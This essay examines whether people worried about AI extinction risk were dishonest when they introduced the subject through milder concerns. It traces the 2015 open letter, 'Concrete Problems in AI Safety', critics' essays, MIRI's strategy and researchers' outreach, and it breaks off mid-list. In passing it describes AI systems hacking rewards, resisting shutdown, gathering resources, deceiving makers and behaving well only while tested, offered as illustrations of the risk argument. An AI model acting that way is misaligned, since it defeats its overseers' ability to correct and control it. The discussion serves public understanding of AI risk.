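# Honesty objections to softened messaging about AI risk

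## What softened messaging was and whom it addressed

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. "Existential risk" also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. For years, many people who worried about these outcomes introduced the subject to outsiders through milder concerns. Softened messaging means doing this while privately believing that extinction is the main concern. Candid messaging means stating extinction risk, and how likely one thinks it is, plainly and early. People who share the worry have argued, mostly since 2023, about whether softened messaging was honest.

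AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. A system that pursues a goal has reason to stop anyone from switching it off and to gather resources, because both help with nearly any goal. The worry is that if the system is much more capable than its makers, and its goal is not quite the one they meant to give it, they may no longer be able to correct it.

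Estimates of the danger vary widely. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem since the early 2000s, expects extinction unless governments halt the technology.

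Before 2023 most machine learning researchers found the idea of existential risk from AI far-fetched. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, pointed out that the idea first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that press coverage using the same imagery put some academics off. The limits of existing systems also gave researchers reason for doubt. A speech recogniser of the time could do nearly as well as a person on clean recordings but fail badly on an accent. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a podcast interview with the researcher Dario Amodei, recalled that Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei guessed that vagueness bothered the sceptics most, since nobody could tell them what working on the problem would involve. MIT Technology Review reported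 in June 2016 that some experts thought talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was harming the field.

A survey that Critch and Krueger quote complicates this picture. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference what would follow if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 48% of respondents wanted society to put more effort into reducing AI's risks. So the typical respondent had not ruled out extinction. But respondents' combined forecast gave such machines only a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, and people can easily leave a 5% chance of such a distant disaster for others to deal with.

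### Two audiences

Researchers usually heard robustness framing, which presented AI safety as the technical problem of making systems behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions. Officials and the public more often heard near-term framing, which presented AI risk through harms already visible, such as job loss, deepfakes or harm to children. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online companion to his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of MIRI gives some typical substitutes: AI-caused unemployment, terrorists using ChatGPT to help make a bioweapon, and the water data centres use for cooling.

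Speakers sometimes softened their requests as well as the topic. SB 1047, a California bill, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares recalls urging the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about the extinction threat.

Robustness framing is better documented than near-term framing. It appears in published papers that anyone can check, whereas near-term framing happened largely in meetings and over dinners, and much of what is known about it comes from people who disapproved of it. The texts written for researchers are therefore the better source on how the messaging was softened.

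### The 2015 open letter

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The institute was open about its purpose. That month Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, quoted the institute's mission as "to mitigate existential risks to humanity". The open letter that came out of the conference, dated 11 January in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), had a different tone.

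The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long, most of them about progress and promise. It says that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and that research should make systems "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its only word for danger is "pitfalls", which it does not specify. It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

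More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Yudkowsky, Soares and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as well as Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI. These five probably would not have agreed to sign any statement about extinction.

The letter referred readers to a longer research agenda that did discuss the graver risk. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) began with labour markets, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Its second half turned to systems that might match or surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It explained why such a system would tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources, and suggested research on "containers" for systems that might misbehave. Near the end, it quoted a Stanford study group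 asking whether superintelligences acting against human wishes might one day "threaten humanity". Alongside this, it gave the view of an earlier panel of AI scientists, who were generally sceptical that machines would improve themselves at runaway speed.

They argued only that a non-negligible chance of building human-level AI was enough to justify spending money on some research into keeping it safe, just as people insure a house without thinking that it will probably burn down. The agenda gives no estimate, from any of its three authors, of how likely the catastrophe was. A patient reader could find the danger there, phrased as a question in another group's words, but it was not in the letter.

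### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Eighteen months later a paper from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley did more than the letter to show what safety work might consist of. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They described five kinds with the help of an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

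- It knocks over a vase because going around would be slower (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision, because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to decide which stray objects are rubbish, and it cannot ask a human about every one (scalable oversight).
- While trying out new techniques it puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It brings the harsh chemicals of a factory floor into an office (distributional shift, a change between the conditions of training and those of use).

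Unlike the letter, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned the extreme scenarios explicitly, but it set them aside. It noted that public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals, but said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. It placed MIRI in a "futurist community" whose work was more philosophical than its own. The conclusion called small accidents a very concrete threat and larger ones "more difficult to gauge". Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper on Google's research blog and similarly described most earlier discussion as hypothetical and speculative. Readers learned that some people worried about something worse and that the paper's authors thought it a poor starting point, but they could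 not tell whether any of the authors expected it to happen.

Amodei was more forthcoming in the interview Conn published that August. He thought humanity might eventually face the extreme scenarios, and explained that a system more powerful than humans with the robot's faults would be roughly what Bostrom had been describing. He called his difference from the long-term worriers "more tactical". He wanted problems he could test now, because research usually advances through repeated testing. He also seemed pleased to report that Etzioni had praised the paper.

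### Who was actually softening

None of this is dishonest unless the speaker privately held the graver view, and the people behind these texts held different views. Etzioni did not hold the graver view. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, but they had been publishing it for years, so their signing a mild letter can hardly be called concealment. The people in between are harder to judge, because their public emphasis was mild and outsiders could not see their private estimates.

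Paul Christiano and Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems" in 2016, and their later statements are only weak evidence of what they thought then. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for giving AI the goals its makers intend), he expects permanent loss of control, and that "most people could die", as Axios reported. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly. Both men made these remarks about a decade after the paper, following rapid progress in AI.

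The conventions of technical writing also affect how much a paper says about existential risk. In 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. The agendas they compared included one by Soares and a MIRI colleague with "superintelligence" in its title. One reason they gave is that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, and authors choose to write about those because they are concrete. They considered this overlap an advantage. If even MIRI's researchers left a long discussion of existential risk out of a technical agenda, its absence from other agendas is weak evidence that the writers were hiding something.

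Testimony about policy work is more direct, though it comes from one side. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote, without naming anyone, that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public.

### The change after 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were voicing the graver view in places where it had rarely appeared. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development. It drew more than 30,000 signers, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The same month, Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in a TIME article. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, also warned the public that year. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind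 joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

This moved the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. MIRI, which had focused mostly on research and technical audiences, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first, partly because officials and the public had been more receptive to its arguments than it expected. By May, its stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The Future of Life Institute made a similar shift. Ten years after the letter about pitfalls, it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and scientific consensus that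 it can be safe. The call has drawn about 134,000 signatures.

The new, franker messaging reached the public unevenly. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was asking why everyone had stopped talking about extinction. Six months later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger publicly backed him. The post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios described an online panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Those odds had been in print for years, but evidently many people had never seen them or had not taken them literally.

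### Three charges and a reply

Critics of softened messaging make three complaints, the most serious of which is deception. In an October 2023 essay, Leahy and Gabe, two entrepreneurs who favour a halt, argued that hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably leaves others with false beliefs is lying, whatever the intention. This is broader than the usual meaning of lying, which is asserting something one believes is false in order to be believed. Misleading someone means causing a false belief through true statements, emphasis or omission. Withholding means not volunteering a belief, without trying to create a false one. Much of the dispute is about which of these the people who softened their messages were doing.

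Another complaint is that softening makes the speaker less credible. Soares argues that when speakers use arguments they privately consider secondary, those arguments tend to sound slightly wrong, and listeners conclude that the speaker is either confused or not being frank.

The remaining objection is that describing the field as being about robustness will attract recruits who care about robustness. MIRI complained in 2024 that most alignment work was "orthogonal to the core difficulties". That is a judgement about the work, and it would take a further argument to show that the way the field advertised itself was to blame.

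Defenders answer that softened messaging was ordinary adaptation to an audience and deceived nobody. The first commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay agreed that hiding one's beliefs as the essay described is misleading, but said most people would not call it a lie. The commenter also saw nothing dishonest in campaigning for a second-best policy that might pass, as long as campaigners don't misstate which policy they prefer.

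## The case that softened messaging was dishonest

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 essay by Connor Leahy and Gabe (Gabriel Alfour), made the fullest case that softened messaging was deceptive. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Alfour founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture with Leahy in 2022 and also advises ControlAI, an AI policy nonprofit. The two had been discussing a halt to AI development with investors, politicians and other people who worried about the risk. They wrote that too many of the people who worried wanted a halt themselves but had a theory about why they shouldn't say so.

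### The 2023 essay

The essay is angry and not very orderly. As an argument it goes roughly like this:

1. Many people who work on AI risk believe that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that unless it stops there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.)
2. They think a stop is politically out of reach, so they campaign for something milder. They expect officials to take them less seriously on the milder thing if they admit to the extreme view, so they keep quiet about it, while taking care never to state an outright falsehood.
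3. Listeners predictably come away with false beliefs about what should be done and about what people who study the risk think.
4. Silence with that predictable result is lying.
5. The speaker gains influence by it, so it is lying for personal gain.
6. Each person who stays quiet makes it costlier for others to speak.
7. So people who think AI progress should stop ought to say so publicly, and put up with the personal cost.

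Leahy and Gabe ended with a fairly modest demand. They said that anyone who held the belief could prove them wrong by writing it down in public.

They supported the claim that silence misleads listeners with their own experience. People had often told them that they were a minority voice and that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them about stopping. If they were right about what the community privately believed, then what it said had misled those people. Whether the silence counts as "lying" is partly a dispute about the word, and the argument is nearly as strong with "misleading" instead.

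The claim of personal gain is the weakest step in the argument. One commenter objected that someone who wants influence in order to keep everyone alive isn't seeking it for themselves in the ordinary sense, and that calling this personal gain would make any practical step towards an unselfish goal count as well. Another replied that the gain is still personal, because that person will use the influence to promote their own idea of the good. The essay has a better example. It alleges that the heads of AI companies privately admit that progress should stop but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on motive, since a speaker who means well can still leave listeners with the wrong idea.

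Leahy and Gabe also addressed the objection that a lie might be worth telling if it lowered the odds of extinction. They said people should be honest even if they expect honesty to make catastrophe more likely. Hardly anyone who fears extinction will accept that on its own, but they also argued that tactical speakers miss the side effects: they undercut potential allies without knowing it, junior people copy them, and everyone around them learns that lying is acceptable.

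Alfour's follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, allowed some exceptions, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is, or to strangers who pry into one's private life. But he thought that people who find a good reason to make an exception for themselves are most likely wrong. This objection has some force here, because someone who keeps quiet about extinction avoids an awkward conversation as well as a tactical setback, and may not be able to tell which of the two is their motive. Soares, discussing his 2025 essay on courage for MIRI, suspected that many people make this mistake, concluding that a statement far from the consensus would go over badly because they would be uncomfortable saying it.

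### How silence keeps itself going

To people who felt trapped by the limits of respectable opinion, Leahy and Gabe replied: "YOU ARE the Overton window". Behind the slogan is a coordination problem, a situation in which each person does what is sensible given what the others are doing, and the group ends up somewhere that few of its members want to be. It works like this:

1. An adviser privately thinks that AI could well kill everyone. Looking around, the adviser sees almost nobody respectable saying so.
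2. The adviser concludes that saying it would look fringe and would use up credibility needed for other work, and so talks about bioweapons or reliability.
3. Officials hear the milder worries from dozens of respectable people and the grave one from a handful of outsiders. They conclude, reasonably enough, that serious people don't believe it.
4. The next adviser looks around, sees what the first one saw, and makes the same choice.

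Everyone in this loop could be right about what they risk by speaking. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the researchers who focused on existential risk as "very fringe".

The silence can be fragile. Suppose ten advisers hold the grave view, but each will voice it only after three colleagues have. Nobody speaks. Now suppose instead that one adviser is willing to speak alone, another after hearing one colleague, a third after hearing two, and so on up to the tenth. Once the first adviser speaks, all ten eventually do. Before anyone has spoken, an outsider can't tell these two groups apart.

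Alfour blamed the difficulty mainly on a lack of common knowledge. The ten advisers may each suspect, from talk over drinks, that the others are worried too, but not know who would back them up in front of a senator. A public statement reaches everyone at once, and everyone knows that the others have heard it. Alfour argued that each frank statement by a prominent researcher therefore makes the next one easier.

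A small example comes from outside the field. At the end of 2025 Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis, wrote that the fundamental challenge in AI for the next 20 years was avoiding extinction. Congdon (2025), in *An Inconvenient Truth*, quoted the line and added, "I've been hesitant to say this publicly, but I broadly agree". Bloggers risk much less than people who need meetings with officials, so this shows only that such reluctance exists.

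If people stay quiet because nobody wants to go first, they can arrange to speak together. Leahy and Gabe imagined this starting with a joint press release from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety work. Safety staff at the AI companies would echo it, followed by the company heads who agreed. The physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute tried something more practical when the institute was gathering signatures for its call to prohibit superintelligence. Tegmark (2025) recounted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that someone at a leading AI company had told him they would sign if they weren't afraid of harming their career. He invited company employees with the same fear to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did, and let them choose the number. An OpenAI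 employee answered that nobody there would suffer for signing, and that colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047 had met no pushback as far as he knew. If he was right, people were keeping quiet for fear of consequences they were unlikely to face. That is quite possible in a coordination problem, since people who stay quiet don't find out what would happen if they spoke.

Pressure from others also keeps people silent. The most detailed account of this is a comment under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, by someone who had talked to a number of policy staff while evaluating a grant. Many of the staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Almost all of them worried about newcomers "poisoning the well". They feared that enthusiastic young people would get meetings with congressional staff, reveal that they didn't know which coalitions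 mattered, and be laughed at afterwards. When an established think tank brought a similar proposal six months later, people would already associate it with fools. The commenter thought this danger was real, but he guessed that the caution extended to anything that sounded like science fiction, and that the policy people were stopping the Overton window from moving by all trying to stay inside it. One person he spoke to, though, wanted a new advocacy group's message to deliberately differ from that of their own organisation.

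Under the coordination argument, people could honestly misjudge what they could say without being penalized, so individual advisers seem less guilty than the word "lying" suggests. But the argument depends on most advisers privately holding the grave view. If they don't, officials who conclude that serious people don't believe it have understood them correctly.

### MIRI's three reasons

MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 is much milder about the people it disagrees with. Its communications manager wrote that several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window and not use up its credibility by being weird. The manager thought these people were kind and meant well, but said MIRI would not follow their advice, for three reasons.

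MIRI's first reason for speaking candidly was that plenty of organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff were watering down what they privately believed, so the candid role was unfilled and MIRI was well placed to take it. The second was that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and "know when they're being manipulated". The third, which MIRI called probably the most important, was that pragmatic speech would not work. Politicians trade and compromise, and MIRI expected this to weaken any bill until it was useless unless the politicians themselves understood that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children.

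Only the first reason mentions a gap between private and public views, and MIRI uses it to argue for dividing the labour. An organisation could accept that argument and carry on as before, leaving candour to MIRI. The third reason, MIRI's main one, applies mainly to people who share MIRI's goal. A worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development is hard to justify by anything less than the risk of extinction, but an official can support safety reports from AI companies while worrying only about fraud. The third reason therefore gives little guidance to someone who sincerely prefers the smaller measure.

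In its strategy, MIRI also said it thought many people who had long known about the risk had kept silent or talked only to other insiders, and asked them to try talking to their friends and family. It admitted that bluntness might get MIRI itself "discounted or uninvited in the short term".

### Soares's test

Soares proposed that speakers check themselves by asking whether they have communicated "the real core of the situation and its direness as you perceive it". He said this doesn't mean causing as much alarm as possible.

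One of Soares's good examples is a speaker who says the risk isn't tiny and that "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death". Another is someone at an AI company who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that they are building it anyway because they expect to do it better than the next person. Soares thought this statement was courageous if the speaker means it, though he thought building the technology anyway was perhaps a bit cowardly.

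The bad examples are sentences that many people would consider sensible. One speaker says "we can all agree" that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. Another says "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small", the consequences are so large that it deserves attention. These examples are bad only because the first speaker thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing and the second thinks the chance is substantial. A biosecurity specialist whose chief fear was terrorism could say the first sentence honestly.

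The test therefore works well for speakers but poorly for critics, who would have to know what a speaker privately believes. Even people who know each other can disagree about the result. Another participant said that acquaintances who had worked on SB 1047 would happily call it ridiculous that AI companies had no constraints to help "mitigate extreme risks from their work". Soares found that sentence cowardly too. He said "risks" refers to unlikely outcomes, and that nobody in a car heading for a cliff edge would suggest talking about "gravity risks".

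Soares used "courage" to refer to the content of what people say. He granted that arrogance and overconfidence annoy listeners and can cause a backlash. A speaker can tell a senator that he needn't agree, give an honest reading of the evidence, offer to explain it later, and meanwhile work with him on whatever they have in common. The speaker doesn't need to share Soares's pessimism, either. One commenter who rejected MIRI's view that superintelligence would kill everyone still agreed with the advice, and suggested saying with the same confidence that there is a real existential threat and that society should do more about it.

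Another commenter, who put the risk at around 25%, held back for a different reason. He could not honestly announce that the race "is ridiculous and should stop", because he feared that a badly designed stop would make many futures worse. He compared this to the Iranian leftists who argued confidently that the Shah's regime should end and did not foresee how it would end. When someone pointed out that people with such views often leave outsiders thinking they want the race to continue, he agreed that he had sometimes made that mistake and said he was now trying to add that he obviously wished people wouldn't do this. Adding that sentence takes little effort and removes most of the false impression that Leahy and Gabe were complaining about.

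### Respectable alternatives

When Alfour returned to the subject in February 2026, he focused less on what individuals had said than on where the whole field had put its effort. He argued that for a decade the field had kept producing respectable alternatives to telling the public and lawmakers about extinction. An investor who worries about extinction can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join a company's safety department or an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Someone interested in policy can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to policymakers, and a philanthropist can fund any of these.

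Alfour conceded that each choice is defensible on its own. He objected to the pattern, which he thought had delayed the public and its leaders in learning of the danger by about ten years. He called the cause "the Spectre" and said it had grown out of many people's unease, a community that rewards overly clever plans, the drive to build AGI, and the self-interest of people whose careers are tied to AI companies. He did not identify it with any particular person or group. He added that it doesn't feel like avoidance to the people involved, because it looks like professionalism.

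This version of the objection can be true even if nobody said anything misleading. A researcher who studies the inside of neural networks deceives no one, but if a thousand worried people all find something more comfortable to do than warn the public, nobody warns the public. The objection also fits the coordination argument, since a respectable career gives each of them one more reason not to be the first to speak out.

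The diagnosis is hard to test, because almost any work other than warning people can count as a symptom. One critic replied that a good physicist should probably do technical research, and that politicians would be harder to convince if no one had tried to make AI safe and documented the failures. Another said Alfour was treating people in evaluation and policy organisations as morally compromised for not using his methods, and that he would first have to show his methods worked better. Alfour's evidence that they did was ControlAI's reception among British lawmakers. ControlAI had itself campaigned about deepfakes before it focused on extinction, and Alfour counted that period as part of its experience with the Spectre. A critic called the deepfake campaign misleading, which Alfour denied.

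### What the objectors can show

All of these arguments assume that people's private and public views differed. The evidence is mostly testimony about unnamed people. Leahy and Gabe reported conversations, and MIRI wrote of "many of the people" at other organisations. Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the others to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. Afterwards they told him they were surprised at how well plain speaking had gone over. He said he was not free to share all the details of such dinners.

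The witnesses had reason to withhold names, since naming people would have exposed private conversations. But without names, nobody can check whether those people believed what the witnesses say they did. One commenter, who was friendly with many of the groups under attack, thought Leahy and Gabe had got some of them wrong. He said many of these people expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. If so, they weren't hiding a belief that a stop was needed. He still called it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power.

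The grant evaluator's account is the most persuasive because he was not accusing anyone of dishonesty. He thought that most people who argued for AI regulation by citing the danger of bioweapons sincerely believed in that danger, and he declined to call them liars. But he guessed that many to most of them were more worried about an AI takeover and had chosen the bioweapons argument because it was easier to defend. He also guessed that many would play down the takeover risk even if asked about it directly, though he said he had no specific evidence for that.

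One reply to him did name someone, Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters mentioned "various catastrophic projections" and asked Matheny what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered "I don't know" and went on to recommend audits and controls on the supply of computing power. The commenter considered this evasive, given his "best model of Matheny's beliefs". The answer is on video, but the commenter inferred the belief it supposedly concealed, and an uncertain person would also say "I don't know".

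Evidence that insiders hold the grave view has since become much stronger. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction" and that more senior employees were more concerned (Fortune, 2026). Marks was speaking for himself, under his own name, about his colleagues. But the heads of the leading companies had already signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, so his account is better evidence of how seriously people inside the companies take the danger than of whether anyone hid it.

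## The case that softened messaging suited its audience

Defenders of softened messaging can grant that many speakers feared extinction but began by talking about something else. A doctor usually explains what a scan found before giving the odds of survival, and few people would call that deceitful as long as the doctor does give the odds. On this view, people who talked to machine learning researchers about robustness were starting with something their listeners could follow.

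Several separate arguments support this view. Some justify only a delay in raising extinction, while others would justify never raising it. Much of the evidence comes from 2022, when a few people tried to find out what researchers would listen to. Most of their work predates ChatGPT, and they faced a more sceptical audience than a speaker would today.

### Mechanism before conclusion

People can't judge how likely a disaster is until they have some idea of how it would happen. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, compared claims about extinction from AI with claims that nuclear power plants or overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation. He tends to doubt the latter because he can't think of a detailed way for either to kill everyone. He thought academics hearing about AI and extinction for the first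 time were in the same position, and that they concluded the speaker wanted attention or didn't do serious research.

People who build AI can react this way too. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in a large survey about AI's future and later regretted it. He objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

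The mechanism that worries people takes several steps:

1. Developers train a system instead of writing its rules by hand, so they don't know in detail what it has learned to aim for.
2. In conditions unlike its training, it may do something they didn't intend.
3. Almost any aim gives it a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
4. A system that can tell when people are training or testing it may behave well only for as long as it has to.
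5. If it is also more capable than its makers, they may be unable to correct it.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, is an attempt to address the first step, and robustness covers the second. So a speaker who starts with either has begun to explain how extinction could happen.

Many researchers have never encountered the later steps of the argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Respondents who were more familiar with such concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI,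 compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. It may also be that people who are already worried have more reason to read about the problem.

This is a good argument, but it applies only to the order of the explanation. A speaker who stops at the second step has explained how a self-driving car might crash in fog, and the listener has no reason to think the speaker had anything worse in mind.

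### Problems worth recommending anyway

Another argument is that people need no excuse for recommending work they believe in. Someone who expects AI systems to hide their aims has good reason to want better tools for looking inside them. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. If Nanda tells a student that interpretability matters, his advice is sincere whether or not he mentions that estimate.

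Hobbhahn listed several pitches that he thought a speaker could give without mentioning AGI or extinction. One was that machine learning systems fail on inputs unlike their training data, and that this could cause problems "with very powerful systems". Another was that systems have an incentive to deceive once they understand that they are in training. These milder topics still cover most of the reasoning behind concern about extinction. The researchers he approached also pointed him to work on robustness and interpretability that he hadn't known about, some of it exactly what he was looking for.

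Researchers already supported safety work when it was described in milder terms. In the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a strong majority of the 524 respondents thought the field should prioritise it. A speaker who wanted more safety research could therefore ask for it without first settling an argument about extinction.

The sincerity of the recommendation depends on how specific it is. A method that helps an image classifier handle snow probably does little about a system that deceives its makers. A speaker who believes this but still presents robustness in general as the answer to their worries is recommending work they privately think is mostly irrelevant to those worries.

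Academic custom provides a related defence. A number theorist applying for a grant may mention cryptography, though she mainly wants to understand prime numbers. Reviewers know the custom and don't assume the stated use is her whole motive. Critch and Krueger observed something similar in AI safety, where authors tended to write about the smaller problems that their work also addressed. There was also practical pressure, and researchers who needed to publish wrote up the parts of the problem that already had an accepted form. In a discussion of *The role of academia in AI safety*, one participant agreed that it would be great to have well-defined problems that journals and grant agencies could recognise, but said "you can't just wish that into existence".

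The comparison with the number theorist fails in one respect, because her unstated motive makes no difference to anyone else, whereas a researcher who privately thinks that AI may kill everyone holds a belief about the work of the colleagues reading the paper. The custom is also less of an excuse outside universities, because officials may not know about it.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

The advice to begin with technical problems came from experience. As a master's and then a doctoral student, Hobbhahn talked about AI safety with roughly 100 to 200 academics, most of them doctoral students, in settings ranging from short chats to group meetings and invited talks. He spoke to his own lab and to a European machine learning network. He and Nikos Bosse also took a poster, which they had made in about an hour, to two gatherings of roughly 150 and 200 doctoral students.

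Hobbhahn found people more open than he had expected. Most let him make his case and then asked questions. Many at first saw AI as just a tool that would do what people want, so they worried more about governments using it for surveillance than about accidents. After some discussion, they usually agreed that accidents were less far-fetched than they had sounded.

People were less likely to take him seriously when he began with extinction as his reason for working on safety. Some suspected a "Pascal's mugging", an argument for acting on a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous. People showed more interest when he began with uncontrollable systems or interpretability. Students were the most receptive and senior academics the most dismissive, although he had talked to only a handful of professors.

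He advised others, "Don't start with X-risk or alignment". He recommended starting with a technical problem, sending papers such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" instead of blog posts, and suggesting safety work close to what the listener already did. He also gave up trying to convert people. Even those who agreed the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on, and he thought being persuaded by a stranger could feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. When Transformer asked Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, about academics' attitude to alignment, she independently likened their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

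The discussion that followed Hobbhahn's post shows more clearly than his advice how much he himself left out. In the post, he said he generally found it easier not to talk about extinction unless people asked. One reader pointed out that his poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and wondered what he would count as too alarming. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did get to extinction, but only after covering other things. He told another reader that this often took about 30 minutes of back and forth. He also thought it was more persuasive to say that there were plausible arguments for extinction but that experts were very unsure about them than to say "We're all gonna die".

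In a long conversation, then, he was delaying the subject, not hiding it. But he had also counted short chats among his conversations, and people who left after five minutes had presumably gone before he raised it. Those who read the poster would at least have seen the word "catastrophic".

The best objection to his approach came from the reader to whom he gave the 30-minute figure. This reader quoted Hobbhahn's remark that he often met academics who thought AI safety was about fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. The reader argued that some of these misunderstandings would persist if people presented the field without mentioning existential risk, and thought "AGI safety" would be a more honest name. Hobbhahn answered that the name mattered less than the arguments, though in the post he had called the confusion a failure of the AI safety community. He said it usually didn't take long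 to clear up. That is reassuring about the people he talked to, but it doesn't help anyone who heard only an opening pitch from somebody else.

Hobbhahn acknowledges weaknesses in his account. He didn't assign different openings to different people and compare the results. He also became more senior and more practised over the same years in which the conversations got easier, and AI improved enough for people to picture the danger. In a later review of the post, he wrote that audiences had become much more receptive, but by then he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, with few academics among them. He wrote that the idea of people building something smarter than themselves without knowing how to control it turned out to be "quite intuitively scary". That message is much closer to candid messaging than the openings he had recommended for academics.

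Suiting the audience can also mean saying more about extinction. A commenter who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics over six years found that those on the left responded better to arguments about algorithmic bias and unemployment, and libertarians to arguments about censorship and authoritarian control. Conservatives often responded quite well to arguments about extinction, which the commenter thought was because they see civilisation as fragile.

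### The 2022 pilot

Hobbhahn's impressions got some support from a small study that Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns published that December as *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences and showed them introductions to AI safety. The 28 participants rated these from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them. With the three ratings combined, the order from best to worst was:

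1. Jacob Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" (2022), of which they read the introduction and first three posts
2. Gates's own talk about interviews with AI researchers (2022)
3. Sam Bowman on why language researchers should engage with safety concerns (2022)
4. John Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment" (2021)
5. Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" (2014)
6. Paul Christiano's "Current work in AI Alignment" (2019)
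7. Ajeya Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (2021)
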